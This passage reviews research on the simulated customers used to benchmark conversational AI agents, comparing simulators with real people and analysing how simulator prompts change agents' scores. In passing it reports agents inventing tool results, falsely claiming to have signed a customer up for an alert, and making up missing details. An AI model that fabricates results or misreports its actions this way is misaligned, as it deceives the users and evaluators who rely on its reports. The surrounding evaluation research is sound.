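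Newer models still score lower in conversation than with complete instructions. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks and measured a gap of 19.3 points for GPT-4o, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 13.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest gap. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that the drop persists when the model can search a document collection, with every search method tested.

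Li and colleagues then tested how much of the trouble comes from the model's own earlier replies. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again in response to the same user messages. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of those changes would probably have happened on any rerun, and the average gain was only 2.7 points. Filler of the same length as the original replies helped almost as much as the single word, so the content of the old replies matters as well as their length. The user's messages never changed, so the simulator did not cause the effect.

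Not every model does worse when a problem arrives in pieces, and training can reduce the loss. In *SCB* (2026), a test of models that converse in speech, GPT-4o Realtime scored 70.0 per cent on the original spoken problems, 76.6 per cent when they came in pieces, and 81.6 per cent with all the pieces in one turn. Gemini 2.5 Flash's native audio version fell from 85.0 per cent on the original problems to 55.0 per cent when they came in pieces, so the leader on single requests was no longer the best choice for conversation. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to handle piecemeal arithmetic problems and recovered 75 to 100 per cent of the loss.

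In all these experiments the model receives the missing facts whether or not it asks for them. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask. It starts from tasks in a simulated set of nine everyday apps and adds a known gap to each task. A user might ask the agent to return "the shirt I bought last week" when the account shows two, want a size that has sold out, or want to approve a purchase first if the price has gone up. The simulated user has a list of questions and answers that contains the missing information. If the agent's question matches one on the list, the simulated user gives the answer in its own words. Otherwise it replies with something like "Please decide it yourself".

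The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6 per cent of the 516 tasks, and one using GPT-5.5 completed 41.8 per cent. The GPT-5.5 agent completed 78.1 per cent when Chen and colleagues gave it all the answers at the start, and 12.8 per cent when the simulated user refused to tell it anything. Agents asked every question on the list in successful runs, but only about 40 per cent of the questions in failed runs. Some agents didn't notice that information was missing, while others noticed and made it up.

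### Customers who are hard to serve

The simulated users in these tests are patient and keep to the point. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) built four uncooperative ones. One asks for services that the agent can't provide, such as a window seat when the booking system has no seat selection. One digresses, and complains if the agent ignores the digression. One gets angry at delays and refusals, and stays angry. One sends incomplete messages, such as "Book train, 2" or a sentence that breaks off halfway.

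In such a test, the awkward customer may never say what they want, and the agent is then wrongly marked as failing. To guard against this, Shim and colleagues added two modules to τ-bench's simulator, one that tracks which facts the customer has given and one that stops the customer leaving too soon. A model then checked every finished conversation, and the team discarded and reran any in which the customer had left something out. They used 157 tasks from τ-bench and 89 from MultiWOZ, an older collection of travel and restaurant bookings, and ran each four times.

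| Simulated customer | GPT-4.1-mini, τ-bench | Qwen3-235B, τ-bench | Llama 3.1 70B, τ-bench | Average relative loss, five models, both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 45.5% | 41.4% | 21.8% | – |
| Asks for unavailable services | 41.7% | 36.8% | 18.5% | 12% |
| Digresses | 39.5% | 32.3% | 14.7% | 29% |
| Impatient | 45.1% | 37.6% | 17.8% | 11% |
| Sends incomplete messages | 45.4% | 39.3% | 16.4% | 18% |

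Digression did the most harm, because agents occupied with small talk more often failed to make the booking at all. Anger did less harm than one might expect, and some of that harm came from the test's 30-step limit, since agents apologised more and each apology used up part of the limit. The largest Qwen model responded to impossible requests by inventing results from functions it had never called.

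Difficult customers do not always make an agent perform much worse. On τ-bench, impatience or incomplete messages barely affected GPT-4.1-mini, but its score fell from 45.5 to 34.6 per cent with a customer who both digressed and sent incomplete messages. With a simpler simulator, which had the same behaviours only as descriptions in its prompt, the agent scored higher with the difficult customer (44.4 per cent) than with the cooperative one (38.9 per cent). Judges who compared the two simulators found the more elaborate one more realistic about 60 per cent of the time, a modest margin.

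Even when it was meant to be cooperative, the prompt-only simulator gave the agent everything it needed in 87.8 per cent of its τ-bench conversations, compared with 97.5 per cent for the simulator with the tracking module. Without the check on finished conversations, many of the conversations with missing information would have been counted as agent failures.

### What turned up in two product agents

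Benchmarks use invented businesses, but *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) used simulated customers to test two agents for actual platforms, a shopping assistant on Shopify and a support agent for an international education company. It compared a simulator that could only click through the web pages, one that could only fetch information by calling functions, and a hybrid that could do both. Each simulator held 100 conversations with each agent. One language model graded the agents' replies, and another merged the problems the first one found into a list of distinct failures.

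With GPT-5.4 playing the customer, the hybrid found 79 distinct failures in the shopping agent, compared with 69 for the clicking simulator and 64 for the one with functions. In the education agent, the counts were 34, 24 and 30. Nobody knows how many faults the agents had, and the counts depend on a model's judgement, so the examples are more useful to a developer than the totals. The shopping agent made up web addresses from product names. It also told a customer that it had signed them up for a restocking alert, though it had no way to do so. In another conversation, an agent forgot what the customer had said after a failed tool call and repeated its opening greeting.

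A single prompt asking for a product link might have caught the invented addresses, but catching the return to the greeting required a longer conversation, because it could happen only in the middle of a task.

In one pair of conversations, a simulator hid the agent's fault. Both simulated customers wanted to return an item, and the agent asked for an order number. The hybrid simulator gave only the number, and the agent concluded that the order did not exist, when it should have asked for something to verify the account. The clicking simulator had gone through the login and account pages to find its order number, which filled its context with account details. It volunteered those details, and the agent completed the return. Lu and colleagues had not given that simulator any of the agent's information. It had read only what customers could see on their own pages, but it still made the test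 too easy by sharing too much of it.

### Separating the agent's failures from the simulator's

Several of these teams counted how often the simulator itself made mistakes, but their figures are hard to compare because some are shares of conversations, some of failures and some of single replies. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) adds a figure for τ²-Bench from an analysis that sorts failed conversations by whether the agent, the simulated user or the test environment caused the failure.

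| Test | What the team examined | Problems on the customer's side |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, shop tasks | 40 failures by GPT-4o | 4, all from typos or ambiguity in the instruction |
| *τ²-Bench*, shop | Whole conversations | Errors in 40%; errors that made success impossible in 12% |
| *τ²-Bench*, airline | Whole conversations | 47%; 13% |
| *τ²-Bench*, telecoms | Whole conversations | 16%; 6% |
| *VitaBench* | 76 unmet requirements, Claude Opus 4.1 | 9.2% |
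| *CUEing User Simulators* | Failures on τ²-Bench with GPT-5.4 Mini as customer | 29% |
| *AppWorld-UL* | 312 replies by the simulated user | 4 wrong replies |

The simulated customer's errors limit what τ²-Bench scores show about agents. If every serious error made the agent fail its task, a flawless agent would score about 88 per cent on the retail tasks. The simulated telecoms customer was more reliable, possibly because it acts through a fixed set of tools and so has less room to improvise.

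Once failures have been sorted by cause, a team can exclude those the agent didn't cause. In the *CUEing User Simulators* data, agents succeeded in 70 per cent of conversations when GPT-5.4 Mini played the customer with no special method for imitating real users. Excluding failures caused by the simulated customer or the environment raised this to 81 per cent.

The choice of model to play the customer still matters after such a correction. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the customer, the raw success rate was 40 per cent and the corrected rate was 53 per cent. A weak simulator seems to lower the agent's chances in ways that sorting the failures does not detect, perhaps by being vague or confusing without making any single clear mistake. The differences between capable models are smaller, but *Lost in Simulation* found that they could still change an agent's score by up to nine points.

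In AppWorld-UL, changing the model that simulated the user had little effect on the agent's score. Chen and colleagues tested the same GPT-5.5 agent with three models as the user. It completed 39.2 per cent of the tasks with GPT-4.1, 44.5 with GPT-5 and 41.8 with GPT-5.5, a standard deviation of 2.2 points. All three are strong models from one company, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a weaker one. The benchmark's design also gives the simulator little opportunity to affect the outcome. The simulator speaks only when the agent asks it something, has a short list of facts to give, and doesn't decide when the task is over. In τ-bench, by contrast, the simulated customer opens the conversation, chooses what to mention and when, and can end it.

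Because the simulated user in AppWorld-UL only answers questions, it can't wander off the subject, lose patience or break off mid-sentence. The benchmark therefore could not have produced the results that Shim and colleagues got. A developer comparing two versions of an agent has good reason to prefer the restricted user. To find out what goes wrong when a customer is difficult, the developer needs a simulator with more freedom, and then has to read the failed conversations before blaming the agent for them.

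## Simulated users compared with people on the same tasks

To find out whether real customers would handle a request differently from simulated ones, researchers give people the simulator's instructions, connect them to the same agent and compare the conversations. Reading a failed simulated conversation can't answer this, though it can show that the simulator broke its instructions.

### τ-bench with people as the customers

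*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) compared simulated users with people on 165 τ-bench tasks. The researchers recruited 451 US adults to play the customer. Each participant read a task instruction in a side panel, chatted with the agent until the task seemed finished, and then filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, giving 495 conversations. The researchers also had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks, including four that others had trained to imitate users or to sound human. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout, and τ-bench's usual database check determined whether it had succeeded.

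People and models worked from the same task instructions, so differences between their conversations mainly reflect how they used the facts. In one shop task, a customer named Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier that doesn't work well. The human participant asked for the return. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number, the participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The lookup failed, so the participant tried a username with the same postcode. When the agent later asked which order it was, the participant wrote "I am not sure". The conversation took eight turns.

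GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and postcode in a full sentence and added that it didn't remember the order number. The agent found the order immediately. In one message, the simulator then confirmed the item, the order number and a PayPal refund, and thanked the agent. The simulator finished in three turns, and the agent never had to recover from a failed lookup or help a customer who didn't know which order was theirs.

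The averages show the same habits. Only 1.0 per cent of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, against 29.0 per cent of people's. It used a word such as "please", "thanks" or "sorry" in 49.0 per cent of its messages, against 15.3 per cent for people. It also hedged twice as often as people and was more than twice as likely to propose a different approach, where a person might have complained.

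The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, reaching up to 77.8 per cent, and worse with all four specially trained models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the specially trained models' difficulty in following complicated role-play instructions, since these models also resembled people less on most other measures.

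### How the index works

The team combined its measurements into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six components. Four of them compare how people and simulators write and behave. For each feature, such as the share of polite messages, the score is

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's value and H is the value for people. Identical values score 100. GPT-4o's 49.0 per cent of polite messages against people's 15.3 works out at about 48, and its 1.0 per cent of short messages against 29.0 at about 7. The formula ignores direction, so a simulator that is twice as polite as people gets the same 67 as one that is half as polite.

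Another component compares outcomes. The team sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculated the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |p_sim(b) − p_people(b)|

where n_b is the number of tasks in group b, N is the total, and the two p's are the agent's success rates in that group with the simulator and with people. An ECE of 0.12 means that the two rates differ by 12 percentage points on average. The index uses (1 − ECE) × 100. For the remaining component, the model playing the customer fills in the participants' survey, and the score falls as its ratings move away from theirs.

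DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, at 76.0. Comparing the three human groups with one another gave 92.7, so ordinary variation accounts for 7.3 points of the gap to 100.

| Component | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Message length, politeness, use of dashes | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information pattern | Share of words in the first two messages, identifiers per message | 97.9 | 86.6 |
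| Clarification | Hedging, certainty, questions, pushback | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations, changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Task outcomes | The agent's success at each level of difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Survey ratings | Efficiency, smoothness, human-likeness and so on | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Index | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Communication style accounts for more than 40 per cent of DeepSeek's shortfall, and it includes features, such as dashes, that probably don't affect whether an agent can process a refund. DeepSeek was close to the human figure on task outcomes. Gemini 2.5 Flash was even closer, with an ECE of 0.086 against 0.081 between groups of people, but its index was only 61.9. A simulator can write very unlike a customer and still give about the right success rate, so a developer who wants to know how often an agent will succeed should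 look at the outcome component.

Stronger models were not generally better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. The index rose with general ability only among OpenAI's models. In a small trial, a prompt based on the study's own findings lowered the simulator's score.

### Ratings, and the limits of the human baseline

Simulated customers also gave mostly higher survey ratings than participants did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher by 55 per cent of the scale and its overall performance higher by 18 per cent, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete. Some of the difference may come from the study's chat window, which showed participants parts of the agent's reasoning and tool use that a real customer would not see. Some participants said this made the replies look wordy.

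Participants often disagreed with the database check too. They considered the task successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the check, and judged 33 per cent of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check misses most of what customers care about. That seems right for the quality of the conversation, but participants could be wrong about whether the task succeeded, because they couldn't see the database and might not notice a refund that went to the wrong card. The check can also be wrong, because τ-bench's answer keys contain known errors. The 63.6 and 77.8 per cent figures both rely on the check, so they can be compared with each other, but they don't measure how many customers were satisfied.

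The study has other limits, most of which the team states. Participants were acting and had no money at stake. They talked to a single agent model, and three conversations per task are too few to learn much about any one task. All participants lived in the United States, and 89 per cent gave English as their main language. The measure of reactions to errors counts words such as "unacceptable" even in conversations where the agent made no mistake. When the team reran five of the simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, their order by index stayed much the same, but no people talked to that agent.

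The team also had GPT-5 screen the human conversations and kept only those in which the participant had played the role well enough. GPT-5 was stricter than a researcher who judged the same 51 conversations. It accepted 36, of which the researcher agreed with 34, and rejected six that the researcher would have kept. Screening was necessary because careless participants are a poor guide to how customers behave. But it left conversations that are tidier than those a real shop has with its customers, so simulated customers could differ from real ones by more than the comparison shows.

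### Participants in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* tested how far the results depend on which people a simulator stands in for. The study recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most combinations of age and dialect or country. Each participant did four of 18 shop tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout. The instructions left out τ-bench's names and personality descriptions so that participants would write as themselves.

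Before involving any people, the researchers measured how much the choice of simulator affected the agent's success rate. On all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8 with GPT-4o, 71.3 with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rates vary by up to 3.5 points between runs, so the lower three are hard to tell apart, but the rate with Sonnet 4.5 was almost nine points higher than with Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 4.5 may play the customer more competently, or it may have seen τ-bench's tasks in its training data. The researchers could not separate the two explanations.

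The researchers then grouped tasks by how many times the agent had completed them in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer, and picked three tasks from each group, from zero completions to five. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks it had never completed in simulation and 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks it had completed in three of the five runs. The simulation had made the hardest tasks look harder than they were and some moderate ones look easier.

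Among the American participants, the simulator matched Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) less closely than White speakers of Standard American English. Its calibration error was 20.3 points for the AAVE group and 11.7 for the Standard American group. The agent succeeded in 39.4 per cent of conversations with AAVE speakers and 50.6 per cent with Standard American speakers. Among participants over 55, the rates were 33.4 and 52.1 per cent, though only 22 of the older participants spoke AAVE. The gap between dialects remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The design can't show that wording caused the gap, because the two groups differed in race as well as dialect.

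Success rates for participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5 and 46.2 per cent, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. Calibration error, however, was 18.9 points for young Indian participants and 13.0 for young speakers of Standard American English. All of this testing was in English. A software engineer writing in Hindustan Times (*When AI plays the customer*) looked for a published comparison of real and simulated users in any Indian language and found none.

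Simulated conversations were similar in length to those with speakers of Standard American English, averaging 16.2 turns and 13.4 words per customer message, compared with 15.0 turns and 12.6 words. The air-purifier exchange, with three turns against eight, is therefore not typical. Simulated customers asked questions and used polite words about twice as often as people did. The agent more often left out or misstated a figure the customer had asked for when the customer was simulated, and more often made a database change the task didn't call for when the customer was a person.

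### Who was to blame, and in which direction the error runs

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers, and judged who had caused each failure. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9 per cent of the failures and the customer in 40.0 per cent. With human customers, the agent alone was at fault in 24.5 per cent and the customer in 62.2 per cent.

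This complicates the claim that simulators make tests too easy. A participant who forgets to ask for the refund on a gift card fails the task, but a real customer who doesn't mention a gift card probably doesn't want one. Some failures with human participants therefore reflect how carefully paid volunteers follow a script. The same is likely true of the 63.6 per cent at Carnegie Mellon, although the screening there would have removed the worst cases. These failures still have some meaning, because real customers also forget things and contradict themselves, but when the script is hidden it's impossible to distinguish realistic confusion from a participant's inattention.

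Both studies conclude that simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for real ones, but they seem to disagree about the direction of the error. Zhou and colleagues report that tests with simulators overestimate agents' performance, while *Lost in Simulation* reports that they also underestimate it on hard tasks. Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different definitions of a hard task.

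| | Zhou and colleagues | *Lost in Simulation* |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Tasks | 165, shop and airline | 18, shop only |
| How the study sets difficulty | Agent's average success across all the simulators | Agent's success in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (United States) |
| Success with simulators | Up to 77.8%, above the human rate for most general-purpose models | 50% on average, by design |

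*Lost in Simulation* defines the hardest tasks as those on which simulated success was exactly zero. The simulation can only underestimate the agent on these tasks, just as it can only overestimate the agent on tasks with a perfect simulated record. Chance can produce some of the zeros, since an agent that completes a task 30 per cent of the time will fail five runs in a row about 17 per cent of the time. A weaker agent such as GPT-4o also fails more tasks outright, so simulation can only underestimate it on more of them. The 30.8 per cent success rate with people is high enough that something more than chance is probably involved. A simulator that misreads an instruction in the same way on every run would make a task look impossible when it isn't.

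The overall averages in the two studies agree better. *Lost in Simulation* chose equal numbers of tasks at each level, which fixed the simulated average at 50 per cent. The agent did about five points worse with Americans as a whole, and almost exactly as well with speakers of Standard American English. The overestimate is larger in the Carnegie Mellon study, which used a different agent and included some stronger simulators.

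### Reacting to a bad agent

τ-bench's agents are trying to help, and a simulator's patience matters most when the agent is not helpful. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, tested for this directly. The team, at Google, had 897 paid participants shop for clothes through a chat assistant, in 4,146 conversations. About a fifth of the conversations went, without the participant's knowledge, to an assistant that the team had made bad on purpose. It misread keywords, wandered into trivia and searched a deliberately degraded index. After each task, participants went back through the conversation and recorded how they had felt at each turn. With the bad assistant, reported frustration rose from 0.06 to 0.16 on average and satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

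The team then built three simulated shoppers. The first had only a written prompt, which included an instruction to quit if it felt too annoyed. The second also received, for each message, the three most similar conversations from the human data as examples. The third was a Gemini model trained on the human conversations. In the main test, the second and third used only human conversations with the good assistant, and then talked to the bad one.

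Much like people, both of these simulators became more frustrated, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations. The prompted simulator "largely failed to adapt, remaining unnaturally polite and patient", according to Meshi and Goldman (2026), two members of the team. If a new version of an agent is worse than the last, a developer who tests it with a purely prompted simulator may therefore learn very little about it, at least if the test measures the simulator's reaction.

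The evidence for that conclusion covers only one kind of bad assistant in one kind of shop. A language model estimated frustration from the text of the conversations, and its estimates for human shoppers correlated only weakly with the frustration they reported (about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement). Human readers' estimates were no better. The model also exaggerated the difference between the good and bad assistants, but this matters less here because the team used the same model to score human and simulated conversations.

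The simulators reacted like people but were still easy to distinguish from them. A classifier trained on human and simulated conversations told them apart 99 per cent of the time, and one that used only counts of single words and word pairs did so 92 per cent of the time. All three simulators averaged 0.004 on a scale where 1 means certainly human.

People are worse at spotting simulators than a trained classifier is. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a test for coding agents, four annotators compared a session with a real programmer and one with a simulated programmer on the same task, and picked the one they thought was real. They picked the simulated session in 46 per cent of 312 judgements (margin of error 40.5 to 51.6), against 50 per cent for guessing, so they may have been slightly better than chance. This is encouraging for simulators in programming, where users mostly write short technical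 requests, but it doesn't settle whether the agents would have performed equally well with real and simulated users.

A similar style does not guarantee similar behaviour. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that adding 14 real messages to the prompt of a simulated participant in a board-based task raised its stylistic similarity to people from 0.88 to 0.97. But the assistant was less likely to give human participants the correct answer when they thought aloud, and more likely to give it to simulated participants when they did. The simulated participants also gave exact board positions more often than people did. For their causal test, the researchers dropped full simulation and replayed the real participants' messages instead.

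### Assistants trained on simulated users

If a simulator resembles people in the ways that matter, an assistant that learns from it should serve people better. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) judged simulators this way in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained several copies of one small assistant model by trial and error, each in conversation with a different simulated user, and kept everything else the same, including the models that scored the conversations.

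One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on what real users had written to chatbots. The team then had 283 people do a writing task, such as a blog post or a personal statement, with two of the assistants side by side. At each turn the participant chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply.

| Comparison | How often people preferred the first assistant | 95% interval |
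|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing simulator, against the untrained assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9 |
| Trained with the simulator built on real users, against the untrained assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8 |
| Trained with the simulator built on real users, against the one trained with the role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1 |

People saw no benefit from training the assistant with the role-playing simulator, but a developer who tested it with that same simulator would have seen the judging models' score rise from 68.5 to 88.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. When the assistant talked to the simulator built on real users, it scored 72.9, almost ten points below the assistant trained with that simulator.

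Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the role-playing simulator. Starting each conversation with a real user's opening message and adding personality descriptions each helped, but neither closed the gap on a benchmark made from real chatbot conversations. Using a larger model to play the user made no significant difference unless it had also trained on real users' messages. The more realistic simulator had the greatest advantage in creative writing, role-play and editing, and a negligible one in mathematics and coding, where a right answer exists and the user's manner matters less.

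The experiment studied training, which exploits a simulator's weaknesses more than testing does. But a team that writes ten versions of a system prompt, tries each with the same simulated customer and ships the highest scorer is also optimizing for the simulator, though to a lesser degree, and may end up with the prompt that suits the simulator best. The assistant in the experiment was small, had no tools and mostly wrote text, so nobody yet knows how large the effect would be for a support agent.

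### Medical advice

In medicine, simulated users have failed to predict an important result. Adam Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues ran a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK, using ten medical scenarios. Participants had to work out what might be wrong, such as gallstones or anaemia, and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP. Some used an assigned chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

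Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) reports that chatbots tested alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People who used the same chatbots identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2 per cent, no better than the control group. The researchers concluded that neither existing benchmarks nor simulated interactions predict these difficulties. The 94.9 per cent figure did not come from simulated conversations, so it shows how misleading a test without any user can be, but not how closely a simulated patient would match real people.

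The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the chatbot incomplete or incorrect information, and that the chatbots sometimes gave misleading replies. A simulated patient who reports every symptom in the scenario does not reproduce the participants' omissions and errors. All three chatbots are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions, but a test can show this only if the simulated patient leaves something out.

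Simulated patients reproduce medical content fairly well. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared them with the actors who play patients in medical training, using transcripts about respiratory illness. The models matched the actors better on clinical content than on style and emotion. They used a wider vocabulary and far fewer hesitations and filler words, and no model was closest to the actors on every measure. Because actors also work from a script, matching them is a weaker test than matching members of the public.

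### What simulators are still good for

None of these researchers recommends giving up simulated users. At Carnegie Mellon, each of the 31 simulators did the 165 tasks three times, producing about 15,000 conversations, compared with 495 with people. A team can rerun a simulated test with the same customer brief after every change to its agent, whereas a person who has already done a task knows where the difficulties are.

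Comparisons between agents also tend to be safer than absolute scores, because a simulated customer who is too easy for one agent is probably too easy for the next. *HAS-Bench* (2026), which measures how much agents gain from a human participant, checked this on 60 tasks by changing the model that played the human. The size of the gain varied, but it was positive for every pairing of agent and simulator. This agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on one simulator, but it could still be wrong if all the simulators are too cooperative.

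The main gap in the evidence is whether simulated customers would rank several agents in the same order as people. The two τ-bench studies can't show this because each had people talk to only one agent. *SimulatorArena* comes closer, with ratings from 909 human conversations, but those were about maths tutoring and document writing. Suh and colleagues' experiment gives reason for caution, because their role-playing simulator strongly favoured an assistant that people liked no more than the original model it was trained from.

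Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers use simulators to compare many agents, then have people do a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes both easy and hard ones, and report whether the ranking holds. If two agents each have 50 conversations with people and succeed about 64 per cent of the time, the margin of error on the difference between them is roughly 19 points. Giving both agents the same tasks narrows it somewhat. Fifty conversations each would expose a simulator that is badly wrong about which agent is better, but telling apart two agents whose success rates differ by five points would take well over a thousand.

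## Experiments that change what the simulator is told

Comparing simulated customers with real ones shows how much they differ, but not how to make the simulated ones more realistic. The easiest thing for a developer to change is the text the simulator reads, and several teams have varied it while keeping the agent and the tasks the same. They have tested instructions on how to behave, descriptions of real people, rules on when to reveal a fact, and notes on the conversation so far.

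### Taking the stage directions out of τ-bench

Many τ-bench instructions mix what the customer wants with how the customer behaves. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce used GPT-4o to separate the two. If an instruction told the customer to be insistent about a full refund to a PayPal account, GPT-4o kept the refund and the PayPal account but removed the insistence. The team then ran 114 retail and 50 airline tasks under three conditions: the original instructions, the task content alone, and the task content plus a description of how a real person writes. GPT-4.1 was always the agent, and six models each played the customer. The table gives the agent's success rate in per cent.

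| Model playing the customer | Retail: original | Retail: task only | Retail: task and profile | Airline: original | Airline: task only | Airline: task and profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 77.2 | 74.0 | 52.0 | 50.0 | 41.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.1 | 50.9 | 56.6 | 42.0 | 48.0 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5 | 75.4 | 77.2 | 71.6 | 46.0 | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
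| gpt-oss-20b | 53.5 | 63.2 | 47.7 | 44.0 | 38.0 | 45.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 65.8 | 72.8 | 76.3 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 49.3 |
| Mean | 61.4 | 68.4 | 64.9 | 48.7 | 48.3 | 45.1 |

Without the behavioural directives, the agent did better in retail with all six simulated customers, by seven points on average. In the airline tasks, the average hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks. Retail tasks involve several operations in a row, and a difficult customer makes each of them harder. The airline directives mix pressure on the agent with helpful cues about what to ask for next, and the two roughly cancel out.

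Models also exaggerate directives, and by different amounts. When told "You are extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B wrote sobs and choked-back tears between asterisks, while GPT-4o wrote "I'm really upset right now." Removing the directives cut GPT-5-mini's average message from 1,218 to 514 characters and its rate of frustration words from 16.7 to 2.1 per cent. Zhu and colleagues call this "directive amplification" and argue that it makes scores incomparable when different models play the customer.

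Their figures support the first half of that argument better than the second. The directives barely changed GPT-4o's language, yet removing them raised the agent's retail score by 16.7 points, the largest gain with any simulator. With GPT-5-mini, whose language changed most, the agent gained 1.8 points. Theatrical wording therefore can't be the main reason that the original test is harder. The directives also make customers act differently, for example by refusing the first offer. This probably matters more, but word counts don't measure it. The gap between the easiest and the hardest simulated retail customer was 26.3 points both with and without the directives.

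This experiment can't show which condition is closer to real customers, because no people talked to the agent, so the easier test isn't necessarily the less realistic one. There is a hint in the results for another profile Zhu and colleagues wrote, of an ideal customer who is cooperative, clear and decisive. The agent's average retail success was 70.6 per cent with that profile and 68.4 per cent with the task alone, and with four of the six models the ideal customer was slightly harder to serve than the one with no profile. Only GPT-5-mini became much easier to serve, with the agent's success rising from 50.9 to 71.1 per cent. So for most models, a customer told only its task is already about as easy to serve as one told to be ideal.

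### Adding a real person's way of writing

The profiles in the third condition came from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. For each of 7,275 users, GPT-4o wrote up to 15 commands and attached examples from that person's messages. One command is to ask for more options when unsatisfied, with the example "share 10 more". The simulator's prompt gave the profile the highest priority for the style of the messages, while the task determined their content. Each task got a random profile.

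On average, the profiles lowered the agent's success by 3.5 points in retail and 3.2 in the airline. Zhu and colleagues describe this as the effect of a realistic stress test, but the averages are too small and uneven to be strong evidence. Randomly reassigning the profiles changed a simulator's score by more than that, with the best and worst of three runs differing by an average of 5.9 points in retail and 8.0 in the airline. Much of the retail drop comes from gpt-oss-20b, and without it the average drop is 1.1 points. Zhu and colleagues attribute that model's 15.5-point fall to its tendency to ignore system messages, which is puzzling, since a simulator that ignored its profile should have scored as it did without one.

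The individual conversations are more informative than the averages. The team found three patterns in the tasks that succeeded without a profile and failed with one.

A terse profile can make the simulator leave out information. In one airline task, the customer wanted to cancel two particular reservations. Given only the task, the simulator gave both codes and told the agent to leave the other passengers as they were. With a terse profile, it wrote "proceed with cancelling the reservations as listed", and the agent cancelled four reservations.

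Sometimes the agent misunderstands a request because of its style. In the version without a profile, a customer who wanted compensation received a $150 certificate. In capital letters, the request became "GIMME A REFUND PLS", and the agent took it as a request to cancel.

An agreeable profile can also override the task. One instruction requires the customer to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. When the simulator was given a hesitant person's profile, it agreed to cancel the first time the agent offered.

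A shop would want to know about the first two, because real customers are brief and do shout, and a careful agent would have read back the list before cancelling anything. The last is a failure of the simulated customer, and a benchmark is wrong to count it against the agent. Claude 3 Sonnet shows the opposite effect. By default it told the agent things that the task required it to withhold, and a terse profile stopped it from doing so, so in this case the style description made it follow the task more closely.

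### Whether the profile produces a better likeness

Zhu and colleagues separately tested how closely simulated users resembled real ones, using 600 WildChat conversations. GPT-4o inferred each person's goal from the first ten messages. A simulated user then pursued that goal with a GPT-4o assistant, once with the goal alone and once with the person's profile as well. GPT-4o compared each new conversation with the original and judged whether the two matched on each of five aspects: demeanour, writing style, technical knowledge, habits of sharing information, and pacing.

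Giving the simulator a profile raised the match rate from 24.2 to 45.3 per cent. Technical knowledge inflates both figures, because it matched 93 per cent of the time with or without a profile. Over the other four aspects, the rate rose from 6.9 to 33.3 per cent, so the judge still saw a mismatch two times in three. Writing style was the hardest to copy, at 26.2 per cent, because GPT-4o struggled to write badly even when told to.

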